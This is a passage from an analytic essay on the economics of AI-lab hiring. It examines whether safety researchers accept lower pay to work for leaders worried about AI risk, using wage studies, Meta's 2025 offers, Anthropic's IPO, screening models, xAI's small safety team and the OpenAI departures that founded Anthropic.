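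Average pay at Anthropic could easily be misleading in the same way. If Anthropic attracts the best researchers, its average pay may exceed a rival's even though each of its researchers turned down more money elsewhere. A good test has to compare what different employers would pay the same person.

### What scientists, Swedes and Brazilian job-seekers give up

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, made that comparison using job offers to biologists finishing their postdoctoral training. Many had received several offers before accepting one, so Stern could compare the pay offered to the same person. Employers that let scientists pursue and publish their own research tended to offer the same scientist less than employers that did not. The result held when Stern left out university jobs, but it depended critically on comparing offers to the same person, as one would expect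 if the firms that allowed such research also hired better scientists.

This is the closest parallel to a safety researcher choosing between labs, because much of what a lab can offer is the freedom to choose problems and publish. Stern also identified an effect that could raise pay. Scientists who publish can give their firm early access to discoveries with commercial uses, and the firm may share the proceeds with them. The lower offers are the net result of both effects, so they could understate how much scientists value the freedom. They also reflect the least that employers thought they could pay, rather than the least that each scientist would have accepted.

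Few workers leave a record of the offers they declined, so studies of whole labour markets have to control for ability in other ways. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, examined pay across the Swedish private sector from 2001 to 2017. They surveyed 300 people online about how environmentally sustainable industries seemed, then compared pay in the top-rated fifth of the 95 industries with pay in the rest. The main analysis covers men, because Sweden's military enlistment tests provide scores for their reasoning ability and for traits such as persistence and emotional stability. It compares men in the same occupation and year, adjusting for those scores, education, experience, family and home municipality.

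Men in the sustainable industries earned about 8.4% less. In occupations that exist in almost every industry, such as accountants and receptionists, the gap was 12.7%. For comparison, Swedish teachers earn roughly 30% less than similar workers, and social workers 20% less.

The gap was smaller, about 5.1%, when the researchers followed individuals who moved between the two groups of industries. Removing hidden differences in ability doesn't seem to explain the drop, since the gap among these movers was 5.0% even without following individuals over time. Among men who stayed in one type of industry, it was 9.7%. Krueger and colleagues suggest that stayers have stronger environmental preferences. Rosen's model doesn't straightforwardly predict a larger gap for that reason, since committed and indifferent workers earn the same in a market with one price. Employers may be able to pay committed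 workers less individually, or stayers may differ in ways that the test scores don't measure.

Jobs in sustainable industries might also be attractive for other reasons, which could explain the lower pay. The researchers found no sign that full-time staff there worked shorter hours, and pay did not grow fast enough later to make up for the lower starting pay. The pay gap also remained after adjusting for perceived work-life balance, career prospects and job security. These checks make other explanations less likely but don't rule them out, because workers were not randomly assigned to industries.

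AI labs are all in one industry, so the most relevant Swedish result is that the firm with the best environmental rating paid about 4% less than its peers in the same industry. That would be $24,000 on a salary of $600,000, which a researcher might not notice among bigger differences in shares. Wages were also higher in years when a firm had a burst of bad press about its environmental, social or governance record. If the same happens at AI labs, one that loses researchers' trust would have to pay more to keep them.

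Both studies use market pay, which reveals more about marginal workers than about how the average person feels. An experiment can measure the average directly. For *Polarizing Corporations* (2024), Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues worked with Catho, a large Brazilian job site, in late 2022. They asked job-seekers to rate 20 invented job advertisements each from one to seven, and analysed 1,206 responses. The job-seekers knew the advertisements were invented, but they also knew Catho would use their ratings to recommend real jobs, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. The researchers randomly varied the pay, the benefits and whether the advertisement mentioned good environmental, social or governance (ESG) practices.

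An ESG signal raised interest in a job as much as a pay increase of about 10% of the average wage, and about 60% as much as being able to work from home. Environmental practices and certification had the clearest effects, while social and governance practices had no statistically significant effect on average.

Groups differ widely around this average. Using the ratings in a model of the Brazilian labour market, Colonnelli and colleagues estimated that skilled workers valued a firm's ESG activities as much as a pay rise of about 16%, and unskilled workers as much as one of just over 1%. Highly educated, white and politically liberal people cared most about ESG, with no difference by sex or age. Rauter's *Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?* summarises a later comparison of ESG with 17 other job features, in which these groups differed more over ESG than over any other feature.

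Sorting depends on that pattern, because if everyone valued a mission equally, it would save the employer money without changing who worked there. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) find a similar disagreement in actual job moves. Workers agree about which firms pay most but not about which they would rather work for. AI researchers are among the most educated workers, so the Brazilian results give some reason to expect strong preferences among them. But people give up nothing when they rate an advertisement, and a 16% premium for a greener employer is weak evidence of what someone would give up to avoid working for a lab that might cause a catastrophe.

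In the Brazilian model, the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers widens by up to 4% when more firms adopt ESG practices. Skilled workers care more about ESG, and that preference tends to lead them to more productive firms, which can pay them more. This matters for interpreting pay at the labs, because it means people who choose an employer for its values can end up earning more.

### The offers from Meta

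In the summer of 2025, Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg was recruiting for a new superintelligence lab. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) describes reports of $100 million signing bonuses for staff at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. At least seven people left OpenAI for Meta. Amodei said on a podcast that far fewer had left Anthropic, and that some who got offers "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg".

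Anthropic did not try to match the offers. Amodei said that the company assigns each recruit to a level and doesn't negotiate it, and that it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg had picked their name. He thought people stayed because they believed in the mission. He also suggested that Meta was attracting the less committed, and called these "selection effects". The ten-researcher example, which also assumes equal pay for equal work, leads to the same prediction.

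A refused offer is more informative about one person's attachment than ordinary pay is, because someone who declines must value staying at least as much as the money they expect to lose. If staying meant giving up most of the money, even a few refusals of offers this large would imply attachments far stronger than any in the Swedish or Brazilian data.

Anthropic employees who turned down $100 million to stay may not have lost money by doing so. Burleigh's article put the company's value at $61.5 billion in 2025, and a mid-2026 funding round valued it at $965 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Its offer price when it went public in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion, about 24 times the 2025 figure. Each existing share rose by less than that because Anthropic had issued new ones. But a stake worth $5 million at the 2025 valuation would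 have been worth over $100 million at the listing, even if the new shares had reduced its value by a sixth. An employee who held that much and would have forfeited it by leaving lost no money by turning down $100 million.

Nobody could be sure of this in 2025, so staff had to rely on their expectations. Those were probably high, since people who think AI will soon transform the world have reason to expect a leading AI company to become very valuable. The same belief can make a researcher both worried about AI and optimistic about Anthropic's shares, which makes it hard to tell whether conviction or money kept them at the company. However, staff could have gone to Meta without giving up any shares they already owned outright.

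The size of the offers is also in doubt. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a Wired report of packages worth up to $300 million over four years, but a Meta spokesperson called such figures false. Meta's chief technology officer told employees that only a few leadership roles commanded premium pay. Amodei gave no count of offers or refusals, and had an obvious interest in describing his staff as loyal. Altman similarly boasted that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. If staff at both labs mostly refused, the refusals are weak evidence that Anthropic's mission is special.

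People who planned to give most of their money away could have taken Meta's $100 million and donated it to AI safety. Refusing it for the sake of the mission implies that they thought their own work at Anthropic would do more good, or that working for Meta would do serious harm. But nothing in these reports indicates that Meta was making such offers to safety researchers. Meta was trying to catch up in building powerful models, so it was probably pursuing mostly the people who build them.

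### When the lab with the mission pays more

Anthropic's listing made many of its employees extremely rich. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from company filings that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share awards. The offer price was $83, an average gain of about $80 per option. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) puts the total at $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million for each of the 5,300 employees.

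The average is far above what a typical employee holds. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million, which would put the median employee near $10 million. Much of the rest belongs to early hires, at least 400 of whom held $100 million or more. Still, few researchers at other labs can have done as well, so judged by what people actually earned, the lab best known for its mission may also have paid the most.

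Comparing what pay packages turned out to be worth can get the sign of the pay differential wrong. Suppose Ash, a lab whose leader warns of catastrophe, offers a researcher $450,000 in salary and $150,000 in shares per year, while another lab, Birch, offers $500,000 in salary and $200,000 in shares. The researcher chooses Ash, giving up $100,000 a year at current share prices. Ash's shares then rise tenfold while Birch's double, making a year's pay worth $1.95 million at Ash and $900,000 at Birch. Someone who looks only at these totals will wrongly conclude that researchers require over $1 million extra to accept Ash's mission.

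Whether the researcher sacrificed anything depends on what they expected the shares to be worth, which salary records don't show. A researcher who foresaw the tenfold rise gave up nothing, but one who thought the shares would probably end up worthless gave up more than $100,000.

Ash's mission may have caused some of the rise in the value of its shares. If the mission attracted better researchers, who built better products, the staff are sharing in profits that their own sorting helped create, much as Stern's publishing scientists might. Their higher pay is then partly a result of sorting, so it shouldn't be treated as evidence against sorting.

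The listing will make some future comparisons easier, because shares that Anthropic grants from now on have a market price, and an outsider can value a new offer on the day the company makes it. The price still includes investors' guesses about the future, but a researcher no longer has to guess when, or whether, they can sell.

Wealth may also change how much the mission matters. Rosen's reasoning implies that richer people will give up some pay for jobs they prefer, and a researcher with $20 million can more easily turn down a rival's offer, or quit over a broken promise, than one who depends on a salary. The Swedish data do not support this. Richer workers were slightly less likely to work in sustainable industries, and the relationship disappeared when Krueger and colleagues followed the same people over time. But ordinary differences in Swedish wealth are a poor guide to how people behave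 after suddenly gaining tens of millions of dollars.

High pay can also weaken sorting by attracting people who don't care about the mission. Fore reports that Anthropic has tried to favour recruits who are motivated more by the work than by the money, and its interviewers have asked applicants about the possibility that the stock will become worthless.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares that pays nothing but gives employees other than the founders a vote on certain limited matters. A researcher who wants some influence over the company might accept a lower salary in return for that vote, a choice that comparing pay alone would not explain.

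### Pay for safety posts

None of these figures is specific to safety researchers, and public information about their pay is scarce. Fortune (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness, at $555,000 a year plus equity, to reduce harms such as those to users' mental health and cybersecurity. Altman warned that the job would be stressful, so some of the pay may compensate for that. The pay for one senior post is also weak evidence of what ordinary safety researchers earn.

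Thinknum's *OpenAI salary data reveals new strategic focus on AI Safety and Security* covers more jobs. The company, which sells data to investors, examined OpenAI's 451 open listings and found a pay premium for the security and safety systems teams. Thinknum interprets this as a sign of OpenAI's priorities. It could also mean that OpenAI has to pay extra to attract safety researchers who distrust it and would rather work elsewhere. Or the teams might be hiring more senior people, or competing for scarce security engineers.

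Data from a single lab cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better test would compare the premium across labs, measured as the ratio of safety researchers' pay to that of engineers of similar seniority at the same lab. A boom in one lab's shares would raise pay for both groups there, so it would have little effect on the ratio. If safety researchers distrust OpenAI more than other engineers do, the ratio should be higher at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Nobody appears to have published the figures needed for this comparison.

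A lower ratio at Anthropic would be good evidence of sorting. If researchers did not care whom they worked for, a leader worried about risk could employ more of them but would still have to pay the going rate. Finding no difference would be much weaker evidence against sorting, because Anthropic may have hired so many safety researchers that the marginal one is indifferent to its mission, even if most of the others would take a large pay cut to stay.

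Anthropic's fixed pay levels make it even harder to infer researchers' preferences from their pay. If a safety researcher earns the same as another engineer at the same level, the popularity of Anthropic's safety jobs cannot lower the pay for them. It will instead attract more applicants for each post, or better ones. Williams describes a study of American doctors and dentists in which Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets used applicant numbers as evidence. Doctors earned about 32% more, and four times as many people applied to medical schools as to dental schools. Friedman and Kuznets concluded that the pay gap was larger than it needed to be to make the two careers equally attractive. By the same reasoning, if Anthropic and OpenAI paid safety researchers the same but Anthropic had several times as many qualified applicants per post, that would indicate a preference for Anthropic that doesn't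 show up in salaries.

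## What leaders' words tell researchers, and how labs select applicants

A researcher who would accept less pay to work for a leader worried about AI risk first has to work out which leaders are worried. This is hard because nobody can see a leader's beliefs, and any lab that wants safety researchers has a reason to sound concerned. Labs have a similar problem judging which applicants are committed, since all of them have a reason to sound that way.

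### When a warning is informative

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that speakers can make without giving anything up. Sincere and insincere leaders can both make such statements, so researchers learn little from them about whether a leader is sincere. Researchers can learn more from an action that requires a sacrifice, but only if the sacrifice is greater for an insincere leader than for a sincere one.

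Suppose that holding back a new model for three months would cost Ash and Birch $50 million each in profit. Ash's leader is afraid of what the model might do and would pay $40 million for the extra time to make it safer, so the net cost of the delay is only $10 million. Birch's leader has no such fear, so the net cost there is the full $50 million. If a reputation for caution saves a lab $30 million in recruiting and pay, only Ash delays, and researchers can infer from the delay that its leader is worried.

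If the reputation were worth $60 million, Birch would delay too, and researchers would learn nothing from the delay. So a given sacrifice is weaker evidence of sincerity when labs compete harder for researchers who care about safety.

A refusal to warn can be more informative than a warning. Signing the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI had very little downside for a leader and probably pleased safety researchers, so even a slightly worried leader had reason to sign. Researchers could learn more about Meta's leaders from their absence from the list of signatories than about Altman from his signature.

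### Speech, commitments, computing power and delays

Speech requires the least sacrifice of any signal leaders send, and a warning may even help a lab by making its products sound powerful. Leaders' words are more informative when they have nothing to recruit for yet, or when the words can hurt them later.

A lab can easily publish a commitment, such as a promise to test models before release, but keeping it is harder, so researchers need to know what would happen if the lab broke it. A lab can make its promise more credible by letting someone else enforce it. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, describes Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can dismiss directors who neglect its mission. An insincere leader has more to fear from such a body than a sincere one does. But Lazzaro adds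 that it is unclear exactly how a dismissal would work, and the power may not deter anyone if the trustees never use it.

A promise of computing power is more specific. Chips that a safety team is using can't be used to train the next product, and an insincere leader minds that more than a sincere one does. Again, the lab gives up nothing until it delivers, and OpenAI never gave its best-known safety team the resources it had promised. Applicants usually have to ask the team's members, who find out quickly whether the chips have arrived.

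A delayed or restricted release is the most convincing of the four because the lab gives up sales immediately. Anthropic limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyber operations, because of safety concerns. It also lost government contracts after refusing to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) casts doubt on whether either decision reduced Anthropic's revenue overall, since its Claude app topped the US app charts after the dispute with the military. If restraint attracts customers, a leader who is insincere about risk would show it too.

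Researchers can also ask people who have worked with the leaders. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios, in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His resignation post said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, and that this was not a marketing stunt. His account is better evidence of sincerity than an executive's own statements, because he is a critic who gave up money to leave. His resignation also suggests that sincere worry may not lead a lab to behave as worried researchers would like.

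### Elon Musk and xAI

Few people have warned about AI for as long as Musk, but The Washington Post found only two or three people on the safety team at his company xAI for most of 2025. At the April 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. He also argued that AI had to stay out of the hands of people trying to make money from it to keep it from "killing us all", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

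Musk's early warnings can't have been a way of recruiting for xAI, which he founded in 2023. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested a different motive, implying that Musk's concern grew whenever somebody else was in control. Musk's actions are mixed evidence. When OpenAI launched as a non-profit in 2015, it announced that he had committed to donating as much as $1 billion over time. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that under questioning he put his contribution at $38 million "in strict monetary terms". Musk said he had begun losing trust in the team around 2017. That is still a large gift to a non-profit, and it cost him far more than a speech would have, but it is less than 4% of the figure OpenAI announced.

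Musk's later actions are harder to reconcile with his words. *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* notes that Musk was already launching his own lab when he signed the 2023 pause letter. That lab is a for-profit company, and Musk agreed under oath that this creates some safety risk.

One explanation for xAI's tiny safety team is that researchers heard all this and did not believe Musk. If so, xAI should have had safety vacancies it could not fill, or could fill only at unusually high pay. No such shortage is publicly known. Musk said in March 2026 that xAI had turned away many talented people over the years, according to Fortune (2026), though he was talking about applicants in general. At least one prominent safety researcher was willing to be associated with xAI at the start, as Fortune (2023) listed Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, among its advisers.

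Safety staff have left xAI, but the team was already tiny before these departures, so they cannot explain its size. Three senior people responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour announced their departures in December 2025. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, followed in February, by which time half of the 12 founders had gone. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) calls the reasons unclear, and Ba thanked Musk when he left. But The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* relays an account in which another former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship.

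The best explanation is that xAI created almost no safety jobs. The Washington Post reports that xAI pushed to recruit safety staff, and advertised new safety jobs, after its chatbot Grok had produced many sexualised images of real people. One of the jobs was building software to detect abuse, spam and threats to children, which has little to do with extinction. A lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, also supports this explanation, although its claims are unproven so far. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports Kim's claim that xAI fired him in September 2025 after he had complained repeatedly about safety, shortly before he was due to present the issues to the company's leaders. Kim now runs a think tank on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). If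 his account is right, xAI already employed someone eager to do safety work but didn't want that work done.

Musk may still be sincere. He may fear AI but think that safety teams do little to make it safer. He testified that the path to safety is to free AI's builders from the need to earn financial returns, and he founded xAI to build a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. A leader with those views would spend money on engineers and chips. The leader effect produces safety jobs only if a leader believes both that AI is dangerous and that safety researchers can make it less so.

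xAI is therefore weak evidence about sorting, because researchers can't sort into posts that don't exist. Researchers' doubts about Musk can't explain the small team either, if they doubt him because it is so small.

### How a firm can tell who is committed

In economics, screening means hiring practices that lead applicants to reveal what they care about. Barigozzi and Burani (2015), in *Competition and Screening with Motivated Workers*, model two firms that compete for the same workers and cannot observe their ability or motivation. One firm has a mission that some workers share, and the other, the standard firm, has none. Unlike the employers in Besley and Ghatak's model, both firms can observe effort. Each firm offers a menu of jobs, each with a required level of effort and a wage, and workers reveal their ability and motivation by the job they choose.

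A unit of effort produces output worth 1 at the mission firm and k at the standard firm. A worker who puts in effort e bears a burden of ce²/2, where c is lower for abler workers. Motivated workers also gain θ per unit of effort, but only at the mission firm. The total value of a pairing is the output plus any gain from the mission, minus the burden of effort. For a motivated worker at the mission firm, that is:

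(1 + θ)e − ce²/2

This is largest when e = (1 + θ)/c, where it equals (1 + θ)²/2c. The same steps give 1/2c for an unmotivated worker at the mission firm and k²/2c for anyone at the standard firm. In the table, Ash is the mission firm and Birch is the standard firm, with k = 1.2, θ = 0.5, and c = 1 for abler researchers and 1.5 for less able ones.

| Researcher | Value created at Ash | Value created at Birch |
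|---|---|---|
| Abler, committed | 1.125 | 0.72 |
| Abler, uncommitted | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Less able, committed | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Less able, uncommitted | 0.33 | 0.48 |

Committed researchers create more value at Ash, and uncommitted ones create more at Birch. Ability doesn't affect this comparison because every expression has the same denominator, 2c. Barigozzi and Burani show that workers sort themselves this way even though neither firm can observe their ability or commitment, provided that k lies between 1 and 1 + θ. Ash's researchers are then as able as Birch's on average, unless commitment is correlated with ability.

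A job's terms can screen applicants. Suppose first that both labs know each researcher's type. Birch's best offer to a more able, committed researcher is a wage of 1.44 for an effort of 1.2, which leaves the researcher 0.72 after the burden of effort. Ash can match that with a wage of only 1.095 for an effort of 1.5, because the researcher also gains 0.75 from the mission. An equally able researcher who didn't care about the mission would be left with −0.03 from Ash's job and would turn it down, so Ash wouldn't have to ask applicants whether they care.

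This saving shrinks when Ash can't tell which researchers are committed. If Ash also offers easier jobs meant for uncommitted people, a committed researcher could take one, so Ash has to pay more to keep committed researchers in the harder jobs. Barigozzi and Burani still find that the mission firm pays less for a wide range of parameter values, and that the most able workers lose the most. But this gap depends on the standard firm being more productive. If the two firms are equally productive, motivated workers earn more at the mission firm.

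In the model, if the mission firm becomes the more productive of the two (k below 1), it can outbid its rival for everyone, and its staff will include people who don't care about the mission at all. A lab with a mission and enormous commercial success is in roughly that position.

### The question about the stock going to zero

Axios reported in August 2026, citing a source familiar with the matter, that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining Anthropic for the right reasons. Every candidate has a culture interview with an employee chosen by the company. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result. Interviewers don't follow a fixed script, and other applicants remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. Candidates also have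 to describe a moral quandary they have faced.

Anthropic has held culture interviews since it began, according to its president, Daniela Amodei. Two former employees said the stock question was added later, and posts on Blind, a site where employees write anonymously, suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025. A company has less need to ask it while its shares might well end up worthless.

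An applicant can easily give the answer Anthropic seems to want, especially now that the question is public. The Decoder reports that failing the culture interview all but ends an application, and that some applicants spend an average of $4,600 on coaching. Aline Lerner, who runs a company that prepares people for interviews, told Bloomberg that a few thousand dollars was worth paying for a salary $200,000 higher. On those figures, coaching pays for itself within a year, on average, if it raises the chance of getting the job by 2.3 percentage points.

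The question can also lead interviewers to reject the wrong people. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had honestly said they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a lasting business. The interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. A committed researcher could feel the same, because the shares might pay for years of safety research elsewhere, or because Anthropic's collapse might leave less careful labs in the lead. Interviewers who prefer a cheerful answer will sometimes accept applicants who fake one and reject committed researchers who answer honestly.

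Willingness to accept low pay is much harder to fake than enthusiasm in an interview. In the earlier example with ten researchers, a lab that paid $120,000 less than its rivals attracted only the five most committed. Someone indifferent to the mission could claim to care about it at the interview but would still lose $120,000 a year by taking the job. If the lab paid enough to attract all ten, an interviewer with five posts to fill would have to identify the five most committed by talking to them. Barigozzi and Burani cite earlier models by Heyes and by Delfgaauw and Dur in which average motivation falls in this way as the wage rises.

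In a model by Handy and Katz, which Barigozzi and Burani also review, lower wages attract managers who are more committed to a non-profit's cause but less able, because the most able can earn more elsewhere. A pay cut also excludes committed people with debts or families to support.

Anthropic has mostly stopped screening applicants by asking them to take a pay cut. It advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*), and it also offered shares. Its refusal to match Meta's offers may still put off people who care only about money. But anyone who expected the shares to rise sharply had a good financial reason to join, so Anthropic has to rely on its culture interview to screen out such people.

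Applicants can rehearse interview answers more easily than they can fake evidence about their past. Palazzolo reports in The Information's *The Cult of Anthropic* that, for many candidates, Anthropic's recruiters ask former colleagues and friends about the candidate's character. A friend can say whether an applicant was giving money to AI safety, or doing badly paid work on it, before concern about the subject became useful in a job interview. One engineer heard from a recruiter that only a small percentage of applicants get through the behavioural interview unscathed. If that is accurate, Anthropic is giving up technically strong people on these grounds, and that sacrifice makes its own professed concern a little more believable to the people it hires.

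### When a lab chooses its mission to suit its recruits

A leader's concern could also result from what researchers want. In *Polarization, Purpose and Profit*, Ferreira and Nikolowa (2025) model firms that care only about profit. Some of these firms still adopt a strong social purpose, because workers' values differ and firms earn most from workers with extreme values.

Each worker's satisfaction with a job is αs + (1 − α)w, where w is the wage, s is how much purpose the job offers, and α, between 0 and 1, is how much the worker cares about purpose relative to pay. Each extra unit of purpose costs the firm more than the last. The firm does best to add purpose until another unit would cost α/(1 − α), the amount of pay the worker would give up for it.

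In this example, purpose costs s²/2, each worker brings in revenue of 1.5, and any worker can get satisfaction of 1 elsewhere. The table gives the most profit a firm could make from each of three kinds of worker.

| Weight on purpose (α) | Purpose offered (s) | Wage (w) | Firm's profit before entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

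The firm profits from the worker who cares mostly about pay because it spends almost nothing on making the job purposeful. It also profits from the worker who most values purpose, because that worker accepts a very low wage in return. It makes nothing from the worker in the middle, because tailoring the job to that worker gains little. If setting up a firm costs 0.1, firms will hire only the workers at the two extremes. Ferreira and Nikolowa conclude that firms end up more divided than the workers they hire from, and that higher entry costs divide them further.

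Entry costs at the frontier of AI are very high, so the model predicts labs at opposite extremes. Staffing at Anthropic and xAI fits this prediction slightly, although their leaders' public statements about risk are much closer together. The prediction that no lab caters to the middle fits less well. Each firm in the model has one worker and one kind of job, whereas a real lab can employ both a worried alignment researcher and an unworried product engineer.

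Barigozzi and Burani suggest a related reason for adopting a mission. Two firms with similar technology compete fiercely for the same workers, and one can escape some of that competition by adopting a mission, even an expensive one. It gains if its committed workers' extra effort and lower wages are worth more to it than the mission costs.

Both arguments imply that a leader who does not fear AI could still profess concern about it to recruit researchers. Ferreira and Nikolowa assume that workers can see exactly what a job offers, so such a leader would also have to supply real purpose, which at an AI lab might mean safety posts, computing power and freedom to publish. The safety posts would then exist because of what researchers believe, and replacing the leader would not remove them as long as researchers still cared. The safety headcount would look the same as under the leader effect,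 even though no leader's belief had created the posts.

Applicants respond to a stated purpose, even in ordinary jobs. In a field experiment by Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), which Ferreira and Nikolowa cite, advertising a firm as socially responsible raised the application rate by 24%. The economists set up the firm and hired real workers, so these people were applying for actual jobs, unlike the Brazilian job-seekers who rated invented advertisements. They also differed in how strongly the social message attracted them, which is necessary for sorting.

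Any firm can put a few lines in an advertisement, so on the signalling argument applicants should have ignored them. They responded anyway, perhaps because they knew nothing else about the firm or because they assumed a firm would not invent good works. Safety researchers deciding between Anthropic and OpenAI can read years of news coverage and often have friends at both labs. They should therefore be influenced less than a stranger by another warning from a chief executive, and more by a broken promise.

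## The OpenAI departures of 2020–21 and 2024

OpenAI has twice lost a large group of staff who worried about AI risk. Some left in late 2020 and early 2021 to found Anthropic. Others left in 2024, after OpenAI had failed to give its main alignment team the computing power it had promised. The details of both episodes only partly fit the apparent pattern of safety researchers leaving a less worried leader for a more worried one.

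### The split that produced Anthropic

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues. They planned a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. Altman said he looked forward to working with them, and Amodei told staff that everyone shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

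The handful of departures turned out to be about a dozen. In an online thread titled *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, readers worked out the names from Twitter and LinkedIn. Jack Clark, who ran policy, and Chris Olah, who ran interpretability, announced their own exits. Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann also left, and Daniela Amodei, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell followed between December and February. Paul Christiano, who led the alignment team, left at about the same time but did not join Anthropic.

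Accounts of the reasons for the split differ. The Financial Times, quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, traced it to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. According to Business Today (2026), Amodei told an interviewer in June 2026 that there was no point arguing with people you don't trust and whose vision you don't share.

Hagey and Jin (2026), in a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima also carried, also describe years of quarrels over power and credit. In 2017 Amodei considered quitting when Greg Brockman, a co-founder, suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, would not be in charge. Amodei then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Amodei also fought to keep Brockman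 off the language-model project, and felt that Altman played down his contributions. When Altman asked him to stay in late 2020, Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman.

Some of these quarrels had little to do with safety, but they are hard to separate from it, because someone who thinks a leader makes conflicting promises about who is in charge has reason to doubt that leader's promises about dangerous models too. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting companies that sell products with companies that do safety research and address AI's dangers. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

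### How many of the safety staff left

Jacob Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) disputes the belief that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers left for Anthropic. Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, wrote that the main alignment group outside interpretability had seven members at the time of the split. By August 2022, four were still at OpenAI and none was at Anthropic. He acknowledged that most interpretability research at OpenAI had stopped after Olah left.

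Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that the count was probably correct but would mislead readers. As he understood it, many people who had joined OpenAI because of safety worked in non-safety jobs, including engineering. Many of them left around the time Amodei did, some for Anthropic and others for Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, or their own projects. Habryka warned that he might be totally wrong.

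Howie Lempel, another commenter, listed 13 people who had gone from OpenAI to Anthropic, including one consultant. He said he did not know why they had left and had not tracked OpenAI's new hires as carefully.

Both sides can be right because they counted different people as safety staff. None of the 13 people on Lempel's list came from Hilton's seven-person team. Two, Olah and Henighan, did technical safety work elsewhere in the company. Adding the policy staff and Daniela Amodei, who oversaw safety and policy, brings the number to six. The other seven mostly built models or ran research, although Dario Amodei had led safety work before his promotion. Including everyone who cared about safety could bring the number to as many as 13.

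Hilton was an OpenAI employee, and Altman had reviewed a draft of his post, but outsiders could check his figure because a published paper lists the team's members. He later edited the post to say that the figure alone did not give a complete picture of the split. In March 2026 he added that many of the post's claims no longer held and that OpenAI's leaders tended to make misleading statements.

OpenAI also rebuilt its alignment staff. Hilton counted about 30 alignment researchers there in August 2022, alongside 15 people in policy and 100 making models more capable. The 30 may include people whom a count of the main team in 2020 would have left out, but a team that had lost most of its members to Anthropic would be unlikely to have grown so much within two years. The new head of alignment, Jan Leike, had already done alignment research at DeepMind, so hiring him did not bring a new person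 into safety work at AI labs.

### Leaders and staff who were the same people

In the Ash and Birch example, a worried leader already runs a lab and researchers choose whether to join it. Anthropic's worried leaders and much of its early safety staff instead founded the lab together.

If all 13 people on Lempel's list had kept their old lines of work at Anthropic, six of them would have been in safety or policy, or 46% of the staff before the company hired anyone else. Hilton's figures imply that alignment and policy researchers made up about 16% of OpenAI's staff in 2022. Anthropic could therefore have started with a share 30 percentage points higher than OpenAI's, even if Amodei had created no posts for outsiders and no researcher had chosen a lab because of its leader's warnings. These figures can't be exact, because roles in a new company are fluid.

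The worry came from a shared background. According to Hagey and Jin, in 2016 the Amodeis lived in a San Francisco group house with Holden Karnofsky, who had founded a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism. This movement tries to do as much good as possible, and its members were among the first to take the dangers of AI seriously. Karnofsky later joined OpenAI's board and married Daniela Amodei. People in this circle became Anthropic's leaders and some of its first employees, so leaders' beliefs and safety staffing would be correlated without either causing the other.

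Some of the engineers may well have followed Dario Amodei. Hagey and Jin describe a group that coalesced around him, and Habryka had heard that he took two of OpenAI's four best engineers. But these people had worked with him for years and knew what he thought without needing public warnings. In 2016 he had argued against telling the general public how fast AI might develop, preferring to tell the government first. His professed concern became prominent only later, so it cannot have attracted the founding staff.

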